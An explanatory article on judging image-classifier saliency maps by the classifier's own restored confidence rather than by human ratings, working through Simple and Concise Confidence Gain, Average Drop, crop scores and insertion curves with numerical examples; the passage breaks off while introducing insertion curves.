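# Testing a highlighted image region by the classifier's own accuracy instead of human ratings

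## What a highlighted region is supposed to show, and how people have judged it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as breeds of dog or kinds of room. Most of the early work on this subject uses convolutional neural networks, which pass the picture through successive layers of learned filters. Nobody can tell why such a network chose "husky" for a particular photograph by reading its millions of learned numbers. A saliency method is meant to explain the choice by scoring every pixel on how important it was to the classifier's decision on that image.

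Different saliency methods highlight different pixels in the same picture, as Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), so an analyst needs a way to choose between them. The usual way was to show people the highlighted pixels and ask whether they made sense. In *Classifier-Based Evaluation of Image Feature Importance*, Selvaraj, Veloso and Rosenthal (2018) proposed using the classifier instead. Their test keeps only the highlighted pixels, makes the rest of the picture uninformative, and measures how much of the classifier's confidence is recovered.

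### Class probability, heat map and region

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave Google's Inception network a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. A network of this kind computes a raw score S for every class and converts the scores into class probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)), where the sum runs over all classes k.

The probabilities add up to 1. For this photograph the highest were 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador. Researchers often call the class probability the classifier's "confidence". Because every class's probability has the same sum in its denominator, a class can lose probability when its own score falls or when another class's score rises.

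Ribeiro and colleagues used their own method, LIME, to find which parts of the picture contributed to each class probability. LIME cuts the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches and records the class probability each time. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, which gives each patch a weight. Drawn over the picture, these weights make a heat map, which has one value per pixel, though in LIME all the pixels in a patch share a value. Keeping only the pixels with the highest values leaves a region, also called a mask. Ribeiro and colleagues kept at most ten patches and greyed out everything else. The region for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which they think explains why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

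A heat map is always made for one class, so the same photograph has different maps for "husky" and "Labrador". Even for a single class, it is not always clear what the map is meant to explain. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) find no consensus on what these maps are for, and distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?". Fur texture may matter a lot for telling those two breeds apart but hardly at all for telling a dog from a cat.

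### Four saliency methods

Occlusion is the most direct way to find which pixels matter to a classifier. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The most important pixels are those under the square when the probability drops most. A large square gives a crude map because it covers many pixels at once.

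The gradient method comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). The method computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, and uses its magnitude as the pixel's importance. One backward pass through the network covers the whole image, but the important pixels tend to be scattered instead of forming connected patches.

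*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced contrastive marginal winning probability (C-MWP). The method starts from the output for one class and passes probability down through the network, giving larger shares to neurons that are active and have strong positive connections to the layer above. It then repeats this for an artificial opposite class and subtracts the second map from the first. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, subtracting the "non-elephant" map from the "elephant" map makes the elephant stand out from the zebra.

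*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer, where each "feature map" shows where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 values for the widely used network VGG-16, which has to be stretched to cover the picture.

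### Enough on its own, or impossible to do without

Highlighting a region can mean that it is sufficient, so the classifier still recognises the class from the region alone, or that it is necessary, so recognition fails once the region is removed. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defines a region for each claim. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification by itself, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents one.

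The smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region can look very different. In Dabkowski and Gal's example, a photograph of seals, the smallest sufficient region is tiny and shows only part of one seal's face and some whiskers. A person would have trouble saying what it was, but the classifier is over 90% confident that it is a seal. The smallest destroying region is much larger, presumably because hiding one seal has little effect while the others remain visible.

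Occlusion tests something close to necessity. One of Zeiler and Fergus's test pictures contains a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. For most positions of the grey square, the network's top answer stays "Pomeranian", but when the square covers the dog's face and leaves the ball visible, the answer becomes "tennis ball". The face is therefore necessary, at least when the ball is in the picture. The experiment doesn't show whether the face would also be sufficient, because it never showed the face alone.

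*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a stricter standard, under which an explanation should mark all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. The scrap of seal would probably fail it despite being sufficient, because it leaves out the other animals.

### Asking people

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between "faithfulness", how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and "plausibility", how convincing it is to people. The paper is about language software, but the distinction applies unchanged to heat maps and helps clarify what a human judge can and cannot establish.

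The oldest way to judge heat maps is by inspection. Researchers print a few side by side and leave readers to see which looks best. Readers can only compare each map with their own idea of what matters in the picture, so their judgement is weak evidence about the network. Tomsett and colleagues note that plain edge detection, which involves no network, gives maps that look much like those of several saliency methods.

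Ratings make the same judgement more systematic. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, visualisations from two networks that had both classified the picture correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. One network was more accurate, and a saliency method did well if its visualisations led workers to favour that network. Selvaraj and colleagues object that this is at best an indirect measure, since it assumes that better classifiers also produce better regions. The Grad-CAM team checked faithfulness separately, by comparing their maps with occlusion results, and did not treat the ratings as proof of it.

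Rating studies are still common. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students each scored 60 image-map pairs from 1 to 5, once for whether the explanation gave sufficient information to understand the decision and once for whether they trusted the classification. "Sufficient" here describes the rater's satisfaction, so a high score does not imply that the classifier could recognise anything from the highlighted pixels.

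The pointing game replaces the rater with an annotated object. Zhang and colleagues took the single highest point of a heat map and counted a hit if it fell on an object of the right class or within 15 pixels of one. The object outlines came from existing datasets, so people had made their judgements before anyone computed a heat map. The game is easy to run and repeat, but a method can score fairly well without using a classifier. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.5% on one of the two datasets, PASCAL VOC07, though only 27.7% on the more crowded COCO.

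Inspection, ratings and the pointing game can all penalize a heat map for correctly showing what the classifier uses. Dabkowski and Gal imagine a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class whose pictures contain snow. A classifier could score 100% on polar bears by detecting snow and ignoring the animal. A faithful heat map for this classifier would mark the snow, so it would look wrong to a reader, probably earn poor ratings and miss in the pointing game. An unfaithful map that marked the bear would do well on all three.

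This happens with real pictures. In one that Zhang and colleagues list as a failure, the map for a sink highlights the tap, because taps and sinks usually appear together. If the network does use the tap as evidence for the sink, the map is correct, but the pointing game still counts it as an error. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then labelled huskies in snow as wolves. Before seeing heat maps that marked the snow, 12 of the 27 people in their study mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and afterwards 25 did, so people can make good use of a faithful map. But the researchers knew what the classifier relied on because they had built it that way. Someone using an ordinary network doesn't know what it relies on, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness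 at all, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation.

For some tasks, people can't give even a plausible answer about which region matters. Selvaraj and colleagues had a robot that needed to tell which of six floors of a building it was on from the view outside the lift. The third floor isn't an object that someone could draw a box around, so a person asked which pixels identify it can only guess.

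The same difficulty arises with medical images. A radiologist can outline the lesion, but a classifier may reach its answer without using it. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammograms, therefore measures separately whether the map marks the pixels the classifier uses and whether the classifier uses the lesion. It judges the second by how much more the classifier's score drops when surrounding tissue replaces the lesion than when patches of the same shape elsewhere in the breast are replaced in the same way.

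A better human test has people predict what the classifier will do, a task known as forward simulation. The right answer is whatever the classifier outputs, including its mistakes. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) compares people's predictions with and without saliency maps. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which deals with bird pictures, states that a participant who names the bird correctly still fails if the model got it wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also controls the quality of the explanation, by varying how much a heat map over a time-series plot overlaps the truly decisive stretch (100%, 85%, 70% or 55%).

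When people use a heat map to predict a classifier's output, a map that merely looks plausible is less likely to score well. If the classifier relies on snow, for example, a map that highlights a polar bear does little to help people predict its output. A merely plausible map is more likely to score well when people have to say whether the classifier is right. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to spot the errors, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

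### Damaging the picture, most important parts first

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the first general test of heat maps that did not rely on human judgment. As far as they knew, nobody had yet asked how to evaluate heat maps objectively, although their procedure extends one that Bach and colleagues had used on black-and-white images, flipping pixels in order of importance. Samek and colleagues wrote that a heat map represents the classifier's view and need not match human intuition or even fall on the object.

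Their test treats the heat map as a ranking. It divides the picture into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and replaces the most important patch with random colours, then the next, and so on for 100 steps, by which point 15.7% of the picture is noise. After each step the classifier scores the damaged picture for the class it originally predicted. If f(x₀) is the score for the intact picture and f(xₖ) the score after k steps, the result for L steps is

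1/(L+1) × Σ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)), with k running from 0 to L,

averaged over many pictures. A good ranking makes the score fall early and so gives a large value. To smooth out the luck of the random colours, the researchers repeated the whole process ten times.

In this test, gradient heat maps did worse than a random ordering of the patches on one of three datasets. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the images, which were unlike those the network had learned from.

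Selvaraj and colleagues had two complaints. The random colours may introduce new artefacts, which affect the classifier in unknown ways. Also, when the answer changes from dog to cat, the softmax formula lowers the probability of "dog" whether the damage hid the dog or the noise happened to resemble a cat. Samek and colleagues had chosen random colours on purpose, reasoning that a patch is relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. Ten repetitions average out the accidents of any one draw, but every draw still puts coloured static into the picture, so the complaint about artefacts is fair.

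The other complaint was computing time. A hundred steps repeated ten times means running the classifier 1,000 times to judge one heat map, and Samek and colleagues reported about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation for two configurations of 5,040 pictures each. The replacements that Selvaraj and colleagues proposed, Simple Confidence Gain and Concise Confidence Gain, use no random numbers and work in the opposite direction, starting from an uninformative picture and putting the important pixels back. They therefore test whether a region is sufficient rather than necessary.

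## Measuring how much of the classifier's confidence the region restores

Simple Confidence Gain (SCG) compares the classifier's confidence in one class on three versions of a picture: the original, a degraded copy, and the degraded copy with the highlighted pixels restored. If restoring those pixels recovers most of the lost confidence, the region is nearly sufficient for the classifier.

### Building the three pictures

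The procedure starts from a heat map for the class of interest. Selvaraj and colleagues then take four steps:

1. Keep the ρ (rho) per cent of pixels with the highest values. This gives the region, written as a mask M, where M[i] is 1 if pixel i is in the region and 0 if it isn't.
2. Make the base image B by degrading the whole of the original image I, either with a Gaussian blur 17 pixels wide or by setting every pixel to black.
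3. Make the hybrid image H by putting the original pixels back inside the region, so that H[i] = I[i] where M[i] = 1 and H[i] = B[i] everywhere else.
4. Run the classifier on I, B and H, and write down the probability of the same class each time.

The networks take images of 227 × 227 pixels, or 51,529 in total. The region has about 2,576 pixels at ρ = 5% and about 12,882 at 25%. These pixels don't have to be adjacent.

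Thresholding discards much of the heat map. Two maps that put the same pixels in the top 5% get the same score, even if they rank those pixels differently or assign different values to the rest of the picture. Other ways of cutting out a region would also work, and Selvaraj and colleagues mention graph cuts, which divide an image along its natural boundaries. A fixed percentage has the advantage of giving every saliency method the same area.

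In practice the areas may not be exactly equal. The cut-off can fall in the middle of a LIME patch, where all the pixels have the same value. A Grad-CAM map may have positive values in fewer than ρ per cent of its pixels, and then the rest of the region has to come from pixels with a value of zero. Whoever runs the test should use the same rule for breaking ties for every method.

The base image should give the classifier as little information as possible about the class, but the probability never falls to zero because softmax gives every class a nonzero probability. A network that favored no class would assign 0.17 to each floor of a six-floor building and about 0.003 to each of 365 kinds of scene. A real network may still favor some classes when given a degraded picture. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that an all-black image is an excellent example of the class "night". Because blurred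 and black base images can also produce quite different scores, they choose one in advance and use it for all the regions they compare.

This test needs far fewer classifier runs than the random-colour test of Samek and colleagues. The results for the original and base images apply to every heat map of the same picture and class, so comparing three saliency methods takes five runs, one on each of those two images and one on each of the three hybrids.

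### The formula

Writing p for the probability of the chosen class,

SCG = (p(H) − p(B)) / (p(I) − p(B)).

The denominator is the confidence the classifier lost when the picture was degraded, and the numerator is how much of that confidence the region restores. Rearranging gives p(H) = p(B) + SCG × (p(I) − p(B)), so the score is 0 when the classifier is as confident on the hybrid image as on the base image, and 1 when it is as confident as on the original.

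In an invented example, a classifier gives "husky" a probability of 0.90 on the original photograph and 0.10 on a blurred copy, so blurring lowers it by 0.80. Restoring region A, which covers 25% of the picture, raises the probability to 0.70. Its SCG is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Restoring region B instead, which covers only 5%, raises the probability to 0.30, so its SCG is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

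The base image's probability must be subtracted from both the numerator and the denominator. Without any subtraction, an empty region would score 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11 despite restoring nothing, and it would score 0.50 if the blurred picture already gave "husky" 0.45. Subtracting only from the numerator would bring the empty region's score to 0, but the complete picture would score (0.90 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.89, and that score would vary from picture to picture. With both subtractions, an empty region always scores 0 and the complete picture always scores 1.

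Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, show how much the subtraction can matter. They studied text classifiers and "rationales", the words that people marked as the reason for a label. They measured a rationale's sufficiency as 1 minus the fall in probability when the model sees only those words. One of their datasets contains Wikipedia comments, some of which include personal attacks. A harmless comment usually has nothing to mark, so its rationale is empty or nearly empty. But the model predicts "no attack" for an empty input anyway, so these rationales looked highly sufficient, and one harmless comment with nothing marked scored 0.971 out of 1.

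Their remedy was to rescale sufficiency so that an empty rationale scores 0:

normalised sufficiency = (S(rationale) − S(empty)) / (1 − S(empty)).

Replacing each S by its definition, 1 − (p(full text) − p(words kept)), turns this into

(p(rationale) − p(empty)) / (p(full text) − p(empty)),

which is SCG with an empty text as the base image. (The two are identical as long as the probability falls when words are removed, because Carton and colleagues count a rise as no change.) After rescaling, the rationales for harmless comments turned out to be barely more informative than no words at all. The same could happen with an image classifier that favours one class whenever it can't see much.

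### Reading the score

Selvaraj and colleagues describe their metric as a ratio of accuracies, but accuracy normally means the proportion of pictures a classifier gets right, and their formula uses the probability of one class on one picture. With region A, "husky" has a probability of 0.70, so no other class can have more than 0.30 and the classifier still answers "husky". With region B, "husky" has 0.30. If the other 0.70 is spread thinly over many breeds, the answer is still "husky", but if "malamute" has 0.45, the answer is wrong. The SCG of region B is 0.25 in both cases.

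One way to find out is to measure accuracy as well. Carton and colleagues did this for text by comparing their models' accuracy on full texts and on rationales alone. Selvaraj and colleagues' second metric, Concise Confidence Gain, instead requires the classifier to predict the right class on the hybrid image.

The softmax objection to the random-colour test also applies to SCG, in reverse. Suppose a classifier knows only dogs and cats, and gives a blurred dog a raw score of 1 for "dog" and 3 for "cat". The probability of "dog" is then 0.12. If putting back a region lowers the cat score to 1 and leaves the dog score unchanged, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.50. With an original probability of 0.90, the SCG is about 0.49, although the region didn't raise the dog score. This may be reasonable, since pixels that rule out a cat are evidence for a dog when those are the only two options.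 But the blur itself may have raised the cat score, and SCG can't distinguish a region that provides real evidence against a cat from one that only removes this effect of the blur.

An SCG of 0.75 also doesn't mean that the region holds three quarters of the evidence, because a classifier that is already sure can gain a lot of evidence with little change in its probability. Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), don't flatten out near 1 as probabilities do. Measured in log-odds, region A restores 69% of the loss, which is close to its SCG. But if the original probability were 0.999 instead of 0.90, the same hybrid image would have an SCG of 0.67 and would restore only 33% of the log-odds. High SCG scores on very confident classifications therefore overstate the region's share of the evidence.

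SCG can fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that the paper gives. The score is above 1 if the hybrid image gets a higher probability than the original, which can happen when the region leaves out a distracting background. It is negative if the hybrid gets a lower probability than the base image. In the invented example, a hybrid probability of 0.94 would give a score of 1.05, and one of 0.06 would give −0.05.

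Scores above 1 are probably common. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* tested several methods related to Grad-CAM on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. With one of these methods, Score-CAM, the network ResNet-50 was more confident on the highlighted image than on the original for 46% of the pictures, and VGG-16 was for 25%. The tests dimmed the unimportant pixels instead of blurring them, so the percentages wouldn't carry over exactly to SCG.

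Similar ratios can fall far outside the range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies one to "circuits", small sets of a language model's internal parts that researchers believe perform a task. It reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in the small model Pythia-70m, on a scale where the full model scores 1. The circuit can't contain 348% of what the model knows, so the natural explanation is that it leaves out parts that would normally hold the effect back.

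A small denominator causes more trouble than an occasional overshoot. Suppose the original image gets 0.12 and the base image 0.10. A hybrid at 0.11 scores 0.5, one at 0.13 scores 1.5, and one at 0.09 scores −0.5. Changing the hybrid's probability by 0.01 changes the score by 0.5, compared with only 0.0125 in the husky example. One image with a small denominator can distort an average. Suppose nine images score 0.75 each, and a tenth has a gap of only 0.01 and a hybrid 0.05 below its base image. The tenth scores −5, which lowers the mean to 0.175.

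If the classifier gives the base image a higher probability than the original, the denominator is negative, so a region that raises the probability gets a negative score. Selvaraj and colleagues left such images out of their averages.

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, use the same ratio with two safeguards. They replace any denominator below a small positive number with that number, and they clip the result to between 0 and 1. This prevents any single picture from dominating the average, but a hybrid image that far outdoes the original then scores the same as one that only matches it. For a related score, they also exclude pictures unless the original's probability exceeds the blurred image's by more than one in a million. This rule doesn't depend on the heat map, so all methods are tested on the same pictures. But the threshold is very low. It removes negative gaps but still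 admits a picture with a gap of 0.0001, where tiny fluctuations determine the score. A higher minimum would give steadier results, though only for pictures on which blurring substantially lowers the classifier's probability.

### Which class to score

All three probabilities must refer to the same class, even if the classifier's top prediction changes between the original and the hybrid image. The heat map should be for that class too. Which class to use depends on what the analyst wants to know.

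Scoring the class that the classifier predicted for the original picture tests an explanation of the classifier's actual answer, right or wrong. Martino and Tschiatschek do this, and Carton and colleagues do the same with text. This choice also helps keep the denominator large, because the predicted class has the highest probability on the original picture.

Scoring the true class tests whether the region contains what the classifier needs to classify the image correctly. This is what Selvaraj and colleagues mean by accuracy. The true class is the same as the predicted class when the classifier is right, but when it is wrong, the true class may have little probability even on the original, leaving hardly any confidence to restore. For example, SCG is close to meaningless if "husky" gets 0.05 on the original and 0.04 on the blurred copy.

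Selvaraj and colleagues suggest that an analyst can also pick a wrong label and ask which pixels are responsible for it. For example, Google's network misclassified an acoustic guitar as an electric one. Scoring "electric guitar" tests whether the region with the fretboard is enough to reproduce the mistake, while scoring "acoustic guitar" tests whether a region supports the right answer, to which the network also gave some probability. The same region could score well on both, since the two instruments have a lot in common.

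### Average Drop and Increase in Confidence

Two older measures also show the classifier only the highlighted part of a picture, but they compare it directly with the original and leave out the base image. They come from Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, which introduced a refinement of Grad-CAM meant to work better when a picture contains several objects of the same class. If p(I) is the probability on the original and p(E) the probability on the highlighted image, then for one picture

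drop = 100 × max(0, p(I) − p(E)) / p(I).

Average Drop is the mean percentage drop in confidence over all the pictures, and lower is better. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%, and a rise counts as zero. Increase in Confidence, which other researchers often call Average Increase, is the percentage of pictures for which p(E) is higher than p(I), so higher is better.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't use a hybrid image as the highlighted image. They multiply each pixel of the picture by its value in the heat map, so a pixel with a value of 1 stays the same, one with 0.5 loses half its brightness and one with 0 turns black. Because this uses the values directly, without a threshold, these measures depend on the heat map's values as well as its ranking. Squaring all the values (between 0 and 1) would leave the ranking, and therefore SCG, unchanged, but it would darken the picture and could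 change the drop considerably.

The larger difference is the missing base image. To separate this difference from the effect of dimming, the table shows the results of both formulas on the hybrid images from the husky example.

| Pixels kept | Share of area | Probability of "husky" | SCG | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.10 | 0 | 89% |
| Region B | 5% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 67% |
| Region A | 25% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 22% |
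| All | 100% | 0.90 | 1 | 0% |

The two measures rank the regions in the same order, as they must for a single picture when no hybrid gets a higher probability than the original. They can disagree when the background contributes to the classifier's confidence. If the blurred copy had a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.10, region A's drop would still be 22%, but its SCG would be 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33, because the blurred copy would already supply most of the confidence. The drop equals 100 × (1 − SCG) only when the base image gets a probability of zero. Average Drop is more stable, since it divides by the original probability, which is seldom tiny for a predicted class.

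Chattopadhyay and colleagues used VGG-16 and scored the predicted class. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ did better than Grad-CAM on both measures, with a lower Average Drop (36.84% against 46.56%) and a higher Increase in Confidence (17.05% against 13.42%). On PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ had the lower Average Drop (19.53% against 28.54%), but Grad-CAM had the higher Increase in Confidence (21.43% against 18.96%). They treat the second experiment as further support for Grad-CAM++, although the result is mixed. The two measures can disagree because Increase in Confidence counts the rises regardless of their size, while Average Drop depends on the size of the falls and ignores the rises. Poppi and colleagues consider Increase in Confidence too coarse because it ignores how large the rises are.

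A third measure, Average Gain, accounts for the size of a rise by dividing it by 1 − p(I), the most the probability could have risen. *JAFAR* (2025), which presents a way of sharpening the coarse features inside image networks, reports all three measures. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) omits the two older ones, Average Drop and Increase in Confidence, because the paper on Opti-CAM, another saliency method, had identified a flaw in both.

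### Why the regions must be the same size

If a heat map marks every pixel as important, the hybrid image is the original and SCG is 1. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge this and call 1 the maximum, though a smaller region that gave the classifier more confidence than the original image would score higher. Average Drop has the same weakness. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that a map made entirely of ones gets the best possible result, and Poppi and colleagues built a fake saliency method to exploit this.

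SCG alone therefore doesn't show whether region A is better than region B. Region A restores three times as much confidence but uses five times the area. If both come from the same heat map, region A contains region B, and the comparison only shows that adding the next 20% of the picture restores another 0.50. If they come from two different saliency methods, the analyst should compare both maps at 5% and then both at 25%. At 25%, the method behind region B might restore 0.80, or it might restore no more than it did at 5%. The ranking of the methods can also change with ρ, so an SCG score means little unless the researchers report the percentage of pixels they kept.

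## Taking the size of the region into account

Comparing all methods at the same percentage of the picture is fair, but the analyst has to choose that percentage, and the comparison doesn't reward a method that needs less of the picture. Several metrics therefore combine the classifier's response and the size of the region in a single score. Concise Confidence Gain (CCG) divides the restored confidence by the region's share of the picture. Dabkowski and Gal's crop score similarly balances the classifier's response against the size of a rectangular cut-out, and insertion and deletion curves average the response over every region size from nothing to the whole picture. These metrics can differ sharply in how much they reward a smaller region.

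### Growing the region until the answer is right

CCG makes two changes to SCG: the region has to be enough for a correct classification, and a smaller region scores higher. Selvaraj and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Take the top ρ per cent of pixels, as for SCG, and build the hybrid image.
2. Run the classifier on the hybrid. If its top answer is the class being tested, go to step 4.
3. Otherwise enlarge the region by one "dilation", build a new hybrid and return to step 2.
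4. Compute the score from the final region.

Each dilation adds every pixel that touches the region, including diagonally, so the region gains a border one pixel wide. If H is the final hybrid image and a is the final region's share of the picture's area, then

CCG = (p(H) − p(B)) / ((p(I) − p(B)) × a),

which is the SCG of the final region divided by a.

In the husky example, region A covers 25% of the picture, and the classifier gives "husky" a probability of 0.70 when shown that region. This is already the right answer, so the region doesn't grow, and its CCG is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.0. Region B covers 5% of the picture, and "husky" gets a probability of 0.30. Suppose "malamute" gets 0.45, so the classifier is wrong and region B has to grow. If the classifier first answers "husky" when the region reaches 12% of the picture, with a probability of 0.50, the restored share is (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.80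 = 0.50 and the CCG is 0.50 / 0.12 = 4.2. Region B therefore has the higher CCG, although region A restores more confidence. Selvaraj and colleagues describe SCG as the total information in a region and CCG as its density.

The whole picture always scores 1, because it restores all the confidence and uses all the area. A CCG below 1 means the region restores less confidence per unit of area than the whole picture does. For example, a region that covers 40% of the picture and restores 30% of the confidence scores 0.75. Some of the averages that Selvaraj and colleagues measured are below 1. Such a score is poor but not necessarily worse than chance. A random quarter of the pixels, scattered over a blurred picture, might restore hardly any confidence, and would then score close to 0 if the classifier gave the right answer.

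In theory, CCG can be as high as the number of pixels (51,529 for the networks in the paper) if a single pixel restores everything. The practical limit is much lower because the procedure can enlarge a region but never shrink it. Starting from 25%, a region can't score more than 4 unless the hybrid gets a higher probability than the original. Starting from 5%, the limit is 20. Selvaraj and colleagues recommend CCG for comparing regions of different sizes, but the score still depends on the starting percentage. If regions A and B came from the same heat map, the map would score 3.0 or 4.2 depending on where the analyst started, because an analyst who starts at 25% never tests whether 12% would be enough.

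The effect of dilation also depends on the region's shape. A square covering 5% of the picture grows to about 5.5% after one dilation. If the same 5% consists of isolated dots, each dot becomes a block of nine pixels, and the region can grow to 45%. Selvaraj and colleagues note that masks of equal size can differ after dilation. A saliency method that produces scattered pixels, as the gradient method does, may lose most of its score from a single dilation. In their experiments, the average region needed 10 dilations when it started at 5% of the picture and 6 when it started at 25%. The same numbers of dilations would enlarge a square in the middle of the picture to about 10% and 31%, respectively.

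Dilation also ignores the heat map, adding whatever lies next to the region, even pixels with low importance scores. More than half of region B's final 12% comes from dilation, so the right answer may depend partly on pixels that the saliency method didn't select. Selvaraj and colleagues mention the alternative of raising ρ to add the next most important pixels from the heat map. That seems better for judging the heat map, since every pixel in the final region would then rank highly in it.

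With hundreds of classes, a hybrid can meet the requirement of a correct answer even when the top answer has a low probability. If "husky" comes first with 0.15 on a hybrid that restores 5% of the picture, the restored share is only 0.06, but the CCG is 1.25, which is better than the whole picture. If the classifier gets the original wrong, the procedure may never reach the true class, because growing the region brings the hybrid closer to the misclassified picture. The analyst can avoid this by testing the predicted class instead, or by using only pictures that the classifier gets right.

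Selvaraj and colleagues left out pictures that needed more than 50 dilations, about 5% of the test pictures when they started from ρ = 5%. The highlighted region did worst on these pictures, so leaving them out makes the saliency method look better than it is. It can also distort a comparison between methods, since they may fail on different pictures. Giving each failure a score of 0 would mean that all methods are compared on the same pictures.

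### Cropping the picture to the region

Dabkowski and Gal cut the region out instead of building a hybrid image. They find the tightest rectangle that contains the whole region, enlarge it to the size the classifier expects and record the probability p of the class. If a is the rectangle's share of the picture, the crop score is

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p),

with natural logarithms. Lower is better, so a good crop is small and keeps the probability high.

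The test uses a rectangular crop because a mask can itself affect the classifier. In one of the paper's examples, a mask changes a picture of a tabby cat almost invisibly, but the classifier no longer recognises the cat. A saliency method that produced such masks could get a good or bad score for reasons unrelated to the pixels it selected. Cropping removes the mask's outline and any faint pattern in it, so the classifier sees only pixels from the original picture.

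Suppose two saliency methods each mark 5% of the husky photograph. One marks the face, and the tightest rectangle around its region covers 8% of the picture. If the classifier gives this crop a probability of 0.60 for "husky", the score is log(0.08) − log(0.60) = −2.53 + 0.51 = −2.02. The other method marks pixels all over the dog and the background, so its rectangle covers 80% of the picture. Even if this crop gets a probability of 0.88, the score is only −0.22 + 0.13 = −0.10. The uncropped picture, with a probability of 0.90, scores 0.11. The scattered region therefore does little better than the whole picture, even though it has as many pixels as the region on the face.

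A single stray pixel in a corner can cause this. Real evidence can also be spread out, as when a picture has a bird at each end, and the rectangle must then include everything in between. The crop score treats both cases alike. It suits saliency methods that mark one connected object, such as Dabkowski and Gal's, which trains a second network to draw smooth masks.

Resizing also changes the picture. The crop of the husky's face has to be enlarged about three and a half times in width and height, on average, to fill the classifier's input. Dabkowski and Gal ignore the crop's proportions when they resize it, so a tall, narrow crop is stretched sideways. They report that this seems to work well in practice. But the resulting probability is for an enlarged and perhaps distorted face, which may be easier or harder for the classifier to recognise than the face at its original size.

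The area has a floor of 0.05 because its logarithm falls without limit as the crop shrinks. Without the floor, a one-pixel crop from a picture of 224 × 224 pixels would have an area term of −10.8. If the classifier gave each of 1,000 classes the same probability, the second term would add 6.9, for a total of −3.9. That is lower, and therefore better, than the −3.0 scored by a crop that covers 5% of the picture and has a probability of 1. With the floor, the single pixel scores +3.9. However, the floor also means that a crop of 1% scores no better than a crop of 5% with the same probability.

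Apart from the floor, s is the logarithm of a / p, so it depends on the probability per unit of area. CCG also weighs probability against area, but first subtracts the base image's probability. CCG always gives the whole picture a score of 1, whereas the whole picture's crop score is −log(p), which depends on how confident the classifier was to begin with. Dabkowski and Gal say that a bad score can come from a bad classifier as well as from a bad saliency method. Crop scores are therefore comparable only for the same classifier and the same pictures.

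Dabkowski and Gal measured the score on ImageNet with the network GoogLeNet:

| What the crop contains | Mean crop score |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 1.366 |
| Central box covering half the picture | 0.645 |
| Gradient method | 0.451 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.415 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking network | 0.318 |
| Boxes that people drew around the objects | 0.284 |

Even the best of these averages is positive, because the logarithm heavily penalizes pictures that are hard for the classifier. A probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the score.

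The central box improves on the whole picture by 0.721, of which 0.693, the logarithm of 2, comes from halving the area. It is a useful baseline because it involves no saliency method. All three saliency methods beat it. The masking network does best of the three, but Dabkowski and Gal trained it to keep the class probability high and the mask small, which is close to what the crop score measures. The boxes that people drew score best overall. People drew them without consulting GoogLeNet, so a method can get a good crop score by putting a tight box around the object, without finding anything specific to this classifier.

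### Insertion and deletion curves

CCG and the crop score each evaluate a single region, so their results depend on how the analyst cut it out of the heat map. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) avoid this choice by testing a range of sizes. For the insertion curve, they start with a blurred copy of the picture and restore a fixed number of pixels at a time, the most important first, until the original is back. After each step, they record the classifier's probability for the class. The insertion score is the area under the curve of this probability against the fraction of pixels restored, and a higher score is better.

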